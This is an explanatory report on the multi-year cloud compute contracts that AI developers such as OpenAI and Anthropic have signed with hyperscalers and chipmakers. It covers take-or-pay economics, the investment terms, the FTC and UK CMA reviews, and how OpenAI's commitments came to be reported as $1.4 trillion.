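# Cloud compute commitments and hyperscaler platform strategy in frontier AI

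## What a compute commitment is and why AI developers sign one

A compute commitment is a contract in which a company that trains AI models promises to buy a stated amount of computing capacity from a cloud supplier over several years. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have signed the largest ones, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Both are model developers, meaning that they train frontier AI models and sell access to them, and both rent most of the computers they use to do this.

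Developers need those computers for two jobs. Training builds a model, by running huge amounts of data through many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the work of answering users once the model exists. A developer can more or less schedule its training, but its customers decide how much inference it has to do, and the bill follows them closely. Using AI ten times more heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

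Two kinds of company sell the capacity. Hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run cloud data centres at the largest scale. Neoclouds are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the biggest neoclouds, reported more than 850 megawatts of active power across 43 data centres in its *2025 Annual Report*.

### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data center capacity in electric power because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt would serve around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the launch note for a database that tracks construction by satellite. A site draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, mostly because of cooling, so a one-gigawatt site has about 770 megawatts of computing equipment. It therefore matters whether an announcement gives the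 power for the whole site or only for the computing equipment.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to use, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*, which cites the Financial Times. A month later Epoch AI put the cost of building at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware, or closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. In October 2026 the research firm Bernstein also gave a lower estimate than OpenAI's, $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the chips, as reported in 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Bernstein had just cut its estimate for one rack of Nvidia's newest system from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, so such estimates quickly become outdated.

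Building a gigawatt of capacity also costs a different amount from renting it. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. The estimate rises to $13 billion a year if the hardware stays useful for only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. At $8.5 billion a year, the total over five years is $42.5 billion. If OpenAI's $50 billion figure assumes a rental of about five years, it looks reasonable, since it leaves room for the supplier's profit.

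### Why developers cannot wait until they need it

Among the data centers in Epoch AI's database, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, though the shortest time was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Larger projects take longer. Meta designed its Hyperion site in Louisiana for five gigawatts and is due to complete the first two gigawatts by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

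Developers also have to wait for chips. At the start of April 2026, new installations of Nvidia's Blackwell chips were fully booked until the fourth quarter, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a market survey by Nishball, Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis. A developer that discovered that week that it needed more chips faced a six-month wait. Large orders also arrive in batches. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson describes an order for more than a gigawatt of Google chips, for which lenders expect to release money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

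The wait for grid power depends on the lines and generators nearby, so no single figure would mean much. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) accepts the industry's view that "time-to-power" is the binding physical constraint. Sites with a large grid connection, finished connection studies and permits are therefore scarcer than land. Epoch AI found one neocloud assembling 1.43 gigawatts from five separate sites so that work could proceed on all of them at once. Much announced capacity does not reach the grid on schedule. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the California Energy Commission scales down the requests that utilities report, based on how likely each project looks and how fast it will ramp up.

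Delaying a cluster is expensive because its owner loses the income from renting out the chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values a lost hour on Nvidia's older H100 chip at $2.40, which is what the owner could have charged to rent it out. At that price, a year's delay to a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size of the leading data centres in mid-2024, would lose the owner about $2.1 billion.

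A developer could still try to rent what already exists, in roughly three ways. With on-demand capacity, the cloud company bills by the chip-hour and the customer can stop at any time. Reserved capacity is a fixed quantity for a fixed term, such as a thousand chips for a year. With dedicated capacity, the supplier sets aside, and often builds, whole halls or campuses for one customer. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that large buyers negotiate the last two privately, usually with a minimum spend.

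AI developers sign long contracts partly because on-demand capacity can run out. According to SemiAnalysis, it had sold out across the market in spring 2026, and the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35. Some customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for a newer B200 chip on the spot market, and even 64 older chips in one place were hard to find. A developer that serves millions of people cannot rely on whatever capacity is left. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the data firm Silicon Data found some buyers will pay more than the on-demand price to lock in access, so a discount is not the only reason to sign a long contract.

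By late 2026, the evidence on compute supply was mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in the weeks before it was published. Yet Silicon Data's November figures showed B200 spot prices 28% above May's, with 12-month contract prices up 22% and 24-month contract prices up 14%, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Both reports can be right, since a few weeks of falling prices need not undo six months of rises. But together they make it risky to assume that the shortage of early 2026 will last as long as a five-year contract.

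### Four promises that headlines add together

The most binding promise is a minimum that the buyer owes regardless of use, which lawyers call a take-or-pay term. If the buyer spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference as a shortfall payment. The commitment can start after signing. CoreWeave's committed contracts, for example, generally begin either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity.

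A ceiling, usually marked by the words "up to", limits how much the buyer may take but doesn't set a minimum. Many deals combine a ceiling with a spending commitment. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion for "up to" five gigawatts from Amazon, which makes the five gigawatts a ceiling (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Other wording is less clear. In its annual filing for 2025, CoreWeave states that OpenAI "has committed to pay us up to approximately $11.9 billion", and that phrase alone doesn't establish what OpenAI would owe if it used less.

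A contract that either side can cancel binds the buyer only for the notice period, however long the nominal term. A letter of intent records a deal that two companies hope to sign, and normally obliges neither to buy or supply anything.

Press reports of total commitments often ignore all this. The Financial Times put OpenAI's deals in 2025 at $1 trillion by multiplying 20 gigawatts by $50 billion per gigawatt. That is an estimate of what using the capacity would cost, not a sum of minimum payments. The investment firm InterCapital's $145 billion total for Anthropic includes one contract at its full $45 billion, although either party can leave on 90 days' notice. Three months of that contract cost $3.75 billion.

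Suppose a developer plans to rent 100 megawatts for one year at $10 million per megawatt, a little above Epoch AI's estimate of the supplier's cost. The headline figure is $1 billion whichever document the developer signs. The developer then turns out to need only 50 megawatts.

| What the developer signed | What it owes | How the sum arises |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay, minimum set at 100% | $1 billion | $500 million for use, $500 million shortfall payment |
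| Take-or-pay, minimum set at 80% | $800 million | $500 million for use, $300 million shortfall payment |
| A ceiling of 100 megawatts, no minimum | $500 million | Use only |
| Fixed payments, either side may cancel on three months' notice | $625 million | $250 million for the full 100 megawatts during the notice period, then $375 million to rent 50 megawatts for nine months |
| Letter of intent | Nothing | Any use would need a separate contract, at about $500 million |

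The cancellable contract is the hardest to price. The $625 million figure depends on the developer noticing its mistake on the first day and being able to rent the smaller amount at the old price. If it never gives notice, it owes the full $1 billion. If rents rise by 40% during the notice period, the total is $775 million. The supplier can also cancel, and it would be most tempted to do so during a shortage, when the developer would have the most trouble replacing the capacity.

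Suppliers report these contracts as remaining performance obligation (RPO), the revenue that customers have contracted for but the supplier has not yet earned. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) summarizes RPO as deferred revenue plus backlog. RPO excludes letters of intent, capacity under a contract's ceiling that the customer has not ordered, and payments that the customer could avoid by cancelling without penalty. Companies' own measures can be wider. For example, CoreWeave's "revenue backlog" is its RPO plus other amounts it expects to earn under committed contracts.

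### Why suppliers want the promise before they build

Scarcity explains why a developer would reserve capacity early, but not why it should owe money for capacity it leaves idle. Economists explain that obligation by looking at the supplier's position once the data center is built.

*Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* puts capital recovery, the cost of paying back the hardware, at 87% of the cost of inference. This cost does not fall when chips sit idle. Suppose a supplier whose full cost is $1.00 per chip-hour builds for one developer at an agreed price of $1.10, and once the chips are in place the developer offers only 30 cents. If no other tenant is available, the supplier loses 70 cents per chip-hour by accepting and 87 cents by refusing, so it accepts. It would accept anything above 13 cents, the cost it avoids by leaving the chips idle. Economists call this the hold-up problem.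 They call the spending that creates it a relationship-specific investment, because it is worth far more with one partner than with any other. A supplier that sees this coming will either not build or ask for a promise first.

Natural gas producers had the same difficulty with pipelines decades ago. In *Efficient Adaptation in Long-Term Contracts*, Masten and Crocker (1985) argue that the minimum payment in take-or-pay contracts between the two sets the price of refusing gas. If it is too low, the pipeline can pressure the producer for better terms, and if it is too high, the pipeline keeps taking gas that someone else could put to better use. The right minimum makes the pipeline pay for the loss its refusal would cause. If gas under contract at $10 would sell for $4 elsewhere, the loss is $6, so the minimum should be 60% of the contract price.

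Masten and Crocker found that the best minimum percentage varies with the characteristics of the transaction, and that regulated price ceilings pushed actual minimums above it. They concluded that take-or-pay terms would serve a purpose even without price regulation, contrary to a common view at the time that the terms were merely a by-product of it. Compute contracts, which have no regulated price, are consistent with that conclusion.

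The minimum commitment a compute supplier should require depends on how easily it could rent the chips to someone else. In the spring of 2026, almost anyone would have taken them. SemiAnalysis found that customers were renewing two- and three-year-old H100 contracts at the original rate. A supplier in that market would lose little if a customer left. A gigawatt campus would be harder to rent again, since very few companies could fill one. The supplier also has to set its terms years before it knows what the market will be like.

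Hold-up should affect the length of contracts as well as their minimums. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, tested this using 277 contracts between coal suppliers and electric utilities. He compared the duration agreed at signing with measures of how much each deal depended on investments specific to it. The classic case is a power plant that a utility builds beside a mine, an example that Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) take from his work. Joskow found strong support for the theory, as the parties committed for longer and relied less on repeated bargaining where such investments mattered more.

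Companies choose their investments and their contracts together, so a third factor might drive both. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, partly addressed this problem by studying an outside change, the 1990 amendment to the US Clean Air Act, which altered how utilities bought coal. He compared how contracts changed across utilities that the law affected differently, and again found broad support for the theory.

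The coal result applies only partly to data centres, because a mine cannot move, while a chip can serve any customer who can reach it over a network. CoreWeave's average contract length grew from four years to five during 2025. Joskow's result would predict this if CoreWeave's sites were becoming more specific to their tenants, but financing is a simpler explanation. Epoch AI found that banks and funds will pay for chips and buildings up front, with the equipment as collateral, if a developer has signed to make payments for years. This lets a young developer with little record of steady profits use tens of billions of dollars' worth of hardware without buying it. The loan depends on the developer's promise to pay, which would be worth little to the lender if the developer could cancel at will.

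The spread of such terms in the gas industry is also a warning. In the 1960s and 1970s, pipelines competed for supply partly by offering stronger take-or-pay clauses, until every contract had one, according to *The Take-or-Pay Wars*. Few pipelines worried about the clauses while gas was scarce. When energy prices fell in the 1980s, the pipelines still owed payments under long contracts with fixed and rising prices.

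## 2019 to early 2025, when each developer was tied to one or two clouds

In the first large deals between AI developers and cloud companies, the cloud companies also provided much of the money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI made Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had used Azure since 2016, but before the deal it had also worked with Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to GeekWire.

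OpenAI (2019) said it made its deal with Microsoft because it needed capital for the large amount of computing power its research required. It planned to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for bringing it to market. Building a product was the obvious way to cover the cost, but would have meant changing its focus. In the joint announcement, Microsoft (2019) said that OpenAI would move its services to Azure and that the two companies would develop new supercomputing technology there.

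Some observers suspected that Microsoft was paying largely in Azure credit. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, replied that it was a cash investment, according to SiliconANGLE (2019). Cash and credit differed less in practice because OpenAI could now spend its cloud budget only at Microsoft. *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI* summarizes a New York Times interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that much of the money would ultimately return to Microsoft.

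OpenAI's move to Azure took more than a year. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), cites a change labelled "move to azure" in OpenAI's public code in December 2020, 17 months after the announcement. By then Microsoft had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, which Microsoft said was among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

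### What Microsoft got for $13 billion

The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), described the later terms in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The CMA reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in total by the end of January 2023, but withheld the size of its second investment, in March 2021. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $10 billion in January 2023, so the 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion. The FTC cites press reports of another $750 million in October 2024, which brings the total to $13.75 billion.

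The right to sell OpenAI's technology changed over these rounds. Under the 2019 agreements, only Microsoft could commercialize the partnership's technology. The 2021 agreements let OpenAI do some of this itself. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, the kind of product it had hoped to avoid building, and its inference bill grew with every user.

The January 2023 contract ran for about eight years, to 2030. Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy their capacity. Microsoft was also the exclusive supplier of any other computing OpenAI needed, and OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure. This included its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software.

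Microsoft received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. Both companies could sell products based on the models, within limits that the CMA mostly redacted. Each also received a share of the revenue when the other sold OpenAI's technology, but neither the CMA's decision nor Microsoft's 2025 announcement gives the percentages. As an investor, Microsoft was also entitled to part of OpenAI's profits up to a cap, reportedly $92 billion. Profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

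The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), potentially OpenAI's most valuable technology, to which OpenAI kept exclusive rights. In 2019 OpenAI had described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. This definition is hard to test, and the two companies had opposing financial interests in whether it was met, because an early finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would reduce what Microsoft got for its money. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that the companies removed the AGI clause's last effect on their payments in April 2026.

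Microsoft's licence protected it well as long as OpenAI had not reached AGI. Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft would have the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work alone. OpenAI had no comparable protection if Microsoft fell behind on data centers.

### Anthropic kept two suppliers

Anthropic took money from two cloud companies and gave neither exclusivity. Google invested first, putting in $300 million in early 2023 for a reported 10% stake and becoming Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider", according to Meyer (2023) in *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic’s new AI BFF*. The FTC, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts Google's investment at $550 million early that year and up to $2 billion more that October. Futuriom notes in *Amazon Will Invest Up to $4 Billion in Anthropic* (2023) that Anthropic planned to use large clusters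 of graphics chips and of TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

Amazon followed in September 2023, promising to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. It paid $1.25 billion that month and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). In return, Amazon received convertible notes, which are loans that could turn into non-voting shares. Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider and planned to run most of its workloads there, according to a summary by Gilbane. It also agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's own chips, Trainium and Inferentia, and to keep offering its models on Bedrock, Amazon's model platform. In November 2024 Amazon announced another $4 billion, and AWS also became Anthropic's primary training partner.

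A "primary" provider did not have to be the only one. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that it would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions". The FTC's figures allow a comparison of the three partnerships as they stood just before January 2025.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
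| Developer's reported cloud commitment | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment made with the second $4 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Exclusive supplier? | Yes | No | No |
| Computing | Supercomputers that Microsoft built for OpenAI | Trainium and Inferentia, alongside other chips | TPUs and other companies' chips |

Anthropic's spending commitment to Google was larger than Google's investment in Anthropic, so at least $450 million of it had to come from other investors or from customers. Its first commitment to Amazon equaled Amazon's first investment, and Anthropic reportedly had five years to spend it, an average of $800 million a year.

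Chips can tie a developer to a cloud even when the contract does not. Amazon's chips are available only through AWS, and developers program them with software that works on no other chip. A developer that leaves AWS must therefore rewrite the code it wrote for those chips as well as move its data. The FTC found that at least one cloud company valued its partnership partly because it kept a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips. Anthropic used chips from both Amazon and Google, which required more engineering work but gave it an alternative to either company.

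### How $1 billion comes back

The FTC uses the term "circular spending" when a cloud company invests in a developer that must spend a large part of the money on that company's cloud. As a simplified example of the accounting, suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion in cash for new shares in a developer, and the shares are worth that much. The developer promises to spend $1 billion on the company's cloud, spread evenly over four years. Providing this computing costs the cloud company $700 million, mostly for chips and buildings.

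| Step | Cloud company's accounts | Developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cash falls by $1 billion, and shares worth $1 billion replace it | Cash and shareholders' equity each rise by $1 billion, with no revenue |
| Commitment | Remaining performance obligation rises by $1 billion, with no revenue yet | A future purchase obligation of $1 billion, with no expense yet |
| Each year of use | Revenue of $250 million, costs of $175 million, profit of $75 million | Computing expense of $250 million |
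| After four years | Total revenue of $1 billion and profit of $300 million, and it still holds the shares | The $1 billion has gone on computing, and the developer has whatever models and customers that computing produced |

The cloud company has its $1 billion in cash back, but in effect it has paid for the shares with computing that cost it $700 million to provide. If the developer then fails and the shares become worthless, the company writes off $1 billion, but the $300 million profit from its cloud business reduces its overall loss to $700 million. This is how circular spending can reduce an investor's potential loss, as the FTC suggests.

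That saving depends on there being no other buyer for the capacity. If the cloud company could have sold the same computing to someone else for $1 billion, it would have earned the $300 million profit anyway and kept its original cash, so the failed investment costs it the full $1 billion. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, and Amazon made a similar point that October, so for much of this period the saving was probably smaller than it appears in the accounts.

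The revenue in the example is real, since the developer received computing and used it. But an outside investor can learn little about demand from it, because the supplier provided the money for the purchase. It is also hard to work out from a company's published accounts how much of its growth comes from such revenue, because developers pool cash from investors and customers, and nobody can tell which paid a given cloud bill.

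The example also leaves out the developer's losses. The cloud company usually has to record its share of them if its stake gives it significant influence over the developer. If it held 20% of a developer that had no revenue and no expense except this $1 billion of computing, it would record $200 million of losses over the four years. Those losses would appear separately from the results of the cloud business, which would still show a $300 million profit.

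One cloud company publicly disputed that the investment and the cloud contract were linked, saying that separate teams had negotiated them. But internal documents that the FTC reviewed suggest that several of the companies saw a link. One listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

Another document addressed the risk that the developer would run out of money. The cloud company expected to recover its capital spending even if the developer raised no more funds. It thought a default was unlikely and planned, if one happened, to resell the capacity or use it itself. That plan was reasonable for the clusters of 2023, when other developers were waiting months for chips, but less reasonable for a gigawatt campus.

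### What the FTC found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide documents and written answers about the three partnerships. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices and require companies to answer. The companies supplied material until September 2024. Staff published the results on 17 January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, with statements from members of the incoming FTC majority, as Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025) note in *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*.

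The study is valuable mainly because staff read the private contracts. Confidentiality rules kept them from attributing many of the findings, which is the study's main weakness. For example, a term that appears in "at least one" partnership could belong to any of the three. Staff also did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and did not measure the effect on competition.

The FTC found that the contracts generally committed developers to spending on cloud services, which they could use for training, inference or storage. Some discounts were far larger than those the cloud companies advertised, although FTC staff could not tell how they compared with what other large customers negotiated privately. The FTC said developers might have accepted longer commitments than they otherwise would have because the commitments were bundled with investment and scarce computing, but it had no direct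 evidence of what they would have accepted separately.

Exclusivity took several forms besides a ban on other clouds. One contract in effect required the developer to keep its models on the partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not launch a model on its own service first or keep a much better version there to attract customers. Several contracts also limited the developer's freedom to pass on benefits to other cloud companies. Exclusivity could affect other developers too. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in short bursts but could not sign long contracts.

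The most striking findings concern information, because all three cloud companies also build their own AI models. At least one of them could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. One document describes the partnership as a "crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs, which would help a cloud company decide what to build and where. At least one company planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

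Developers also gained from this closeness, because they could call engineers when a cluster failed and influence the design of the next chip. But a cloud company that knows its customer's costs, sales and plans has an advantage when they negotiate a renewal.

### Why the UK let all three partnerships stand

The CMA had to decide whether the partnerships counted as mergers under UK law. A deal can count if the investor gains at least "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. In addition, either that company's UK revenue must exceed a threshold, which was £70 million in the Anthropic cases, or the two companies must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK.

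In September 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small for it to review, because Anthropic's UK revenue was too low and there was no basis for finding a 25% share. It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon had consistently denied. Amazon welcomed the decision and argued that its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", according to ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*.

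In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA did assess whether Google had influence over Anthropic. It found that Google had no votes or board seat, and that other investors held the same or similar rights to consult Anthropic's management. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on one company. Internal documents showed frequent contact with Google, but most of it concerned technical work. Anthropic welcomed the finding and described itself as an independent company, according to the East Anglian Daily Times.

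Microsoft's case took much longer. The CMA opened it in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him four days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them.

Microsoft admitted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Too much time had passed for the CMA to act on that, so it could intervene only if Microsoft's influence had grown into control. Microsoft replied that OpenAI acted independently, citing OpenAI's partnership with Apple as an example. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, OpenAI made a further submission about Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, but the CMA redacted the details.

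The CMA found that Microsoft's control over computing let it put significant pressure on OpenAI, and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its services and to work with companies that used other clouds. In March 2025 the CMA nevertheless decided that this did not amount to control of OpenAI, partly because the two companies had loosened their exclusive arrangement that January. Critics suggested that government pressure on regulators to favour economic growth had shaped the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The CMA's published reasoning supports a narrower reading of the decision, which it said did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

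The decisions suggest that exclusivity mattered more than the size of the investment. Anthropic could raise billions from two of its suppliers and still turn to one if the other demanded too much. OpenAI did not have that option while its contract required it to buy from Microsoft.

### January 2025, when one supplier was no longer enough

By 2024 the supercomputers in the 2023 contract were no longer enough, and Microsoft and OpenAI had to make additional compute agreements. That October The Information reported, in an article the FTC cites, that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was not supplying servers fast enough. Exclusivity had come to limit OpenAI's growth. It also burdened Microsoft, which had to either build whatever OpenAI wanted or hold back its largest AI partner.

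On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a joint venture to build AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX were to fund it. The partners planned to invest $100 billion at first and $500 billion over four years, according to GeekWire. Microsoft joined as a technology partner but put in no equity, Data Center Dynamics reported.

Microsoft (2025) published its revised terms the same day. OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, and Microsoft allowed it to build additional capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. For other new capacity, a right of first refusal replaced Microsoft's exclusivity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going to anyone else. For example, if OpenAI wanted 500 megawatts and Microsoft agreed to supply 300, OpenAI could buy the remaining 200 from another company.

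The change helped both companies, though unequally. OpenAI no longer had to wait for Microsoft to build, and Microsoft could turn down projects it considered too large or too risky while keeping first choice of the profitable ones. A rival supplier might spend months planning a site for OpenAI and then lose the business to Microsoft, which would discourage some suppliers from trying. The companies ended Microsoft's right to choose first in October 2025, after nine months.

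Microsoft's licence, the revenue sharing and Microsoft's exclusive right to host the API all continued to 2030. OpenAI could use its new suppliers to train models, but it still had to use Azure to serve the companies that built products on its API.

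## 2025 to 2026, when OpenAI signed with many suppliers and then lowered its plan

Between March and November 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with six suppliers besides Microsoft. CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon would rent it computing capacity, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would provide chips. By November, Sam Altman was putting OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion, more than a hundred times what the company earned that year. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending by 2030. By July, OpenAI had raised the plan to $856 billion.

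### Six suppliers in eight months

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave began at $11.9 billion in March 2025 and grew by $4 billion in May and $6.5 billion in September, bringing its maximum value to about $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). Signing in steps limited OpenAI's risk, because if its needs had stopped growing in April, it would not have committed to the last $10.5 billion. The drawback is that a supplier may have no capacity left when the buyer wants more.

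All three steps came during the nine months when Microsoft held a right of first refusal. But CoreWeave described the September addition as capacity for training OpenAI's next models, and Microsoft allowed OpenAI to get that kind of capacity from other providers.

The contract with Oracle, a database company that has become a large cloud supplier, is more than thirteen times as big. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, in addition to the campus Oracle was already running for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI (2025) valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years and named sites in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and the Midwest, later identified as Wisconsin. Payments would average about $60 billion a year, reportedly starting in 2027.

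That works out to $13.3 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, so if the 4.5 gigawatts cover only computing equipment, Oracle has about $4.8 billion a year per gigawatt left for profit and setbacks. Most of that margin would disappear if the chips stayed useful for only three years, because Epoch AI's estimate would then rise to $13 billion. If the 4.5 gigawatts are the power of the whole site, the computing equipment accounts for about 3.5 gigawatts, and OpenAI is paying roughly $17 billion a year for each of those.

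On either reading, $300 billion is a plausible price for using all 4.5 gigawatts. This suggests that the figure is the cost of full use, and that OpenAI might owe less if it used less. The announcement gave no minimum.

The chip agreements are harder to interpret because chips also need a building, power and an operator. Often the cloud company buys the chips and the developer pays for them through its rent. A gigawatt of Nvidia systems at an Oracle campus could therefore be counted in both OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia and its contract with Oracle.

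OpenAI's September 2025 agreement with Nvidia is a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin generation of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Because it is not a purchase contract, the 10 gigawatts is a goal rather than a required minimum. The companies also intended for Nvidia to invest in OpenAI.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI graphics chips, followed on 6 October with an agreement to supply up to 6 gigawatts of chips. AMD was due to deliver the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, and later deliveries depended on milestones, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each.

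OpenAI earns the right to those shares in stages. When it announced the deal, OpenAI said the first stage comes with the first gigawatt and the others as purchases approach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, the highest of them $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial milestones. At $600 a share, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. If OpenAI stopped after one gigawatt, it would forgo most of the shares but would not owe a shortfall payment under the warrant.

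A week later OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips by the end of 2029. They had signed a term sheet, which lists the main terms of a contract not yet concluded. It places much the same obligations on OpenAI as a letter of intent.

The Amazon deal came last, on 3 November, less than a week after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI committed to spend at least $38 billion over seven years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025).

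The Amazon contract also gave OpenAI capacity sooner than the Oracle one, since Oracle still had to build most of what it had promised. OpenAI (2025) announced that it could start using Amazon's data centers immediately and that Amazon aimed to deliver all the capacity, hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, before the end of 2026. OpenAI would then have the full capacity for nearly six years of the seven-year contract. It could also expand the deal in 2027 and beyond, and in February 2026 the two companies added $100 billion over eight years, according to Amazon.

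| Supplier | Date | Term | Capacity | Announced value | Kind of promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | March, May and September 2025 | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Up to $22.4 billion | Spending commitment with a ceiling, minimum unknown |
| Oracle | July 2025 | Five years, reportedly from 2027 | Up to 4.5 gigawatts | More than $300 billion | Spending commitment, with a ceiling on capacity |
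| Nvidia | September 2025 | No end date | At least 10 gigawatts | None for the chips | Letter of intent |
| AMD | October 2025 | Several chip generations, from late 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | None | Ceiling, with later deliveries tied to milestones |
| Broadcom | October 2025 | To the end of 2029 | 10 gigawatts | None | Term sheet, similar to a letter of intent |
| Amazon | November 2025 | Seven years | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | At least $38 billion | Spending commitment with a minimum |

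The last column is an interpretation of the public wording, since the contracts are private. A contract with a ceiling could also have a minimum that neither company has announced. OpenAI may also be able to leave one of the spending commitments early.

### How the total reached $1.4 trillion

In late October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had commitments for about 30 gigawatts at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. In early November he added that this covered the next eight years. The total works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt, which is between Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion and OpenAI's of $50 billion. The $1.4 trillion therefore looks like capacity multiplied by a unit price, like the Financial Times's $1 trillion figure from earlier in October.

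Adding up the contracts gives a better idea of how much of the roughly $1.4 trillion was firm. OpenAI's announced spending with CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon comes to about $360 billion, and in October 2025 it also promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, bringing the sum to about $610 billion. The other $790 billion or so, 56% of the total, must come from agreements without an announced price, mainly the three chip agreements.

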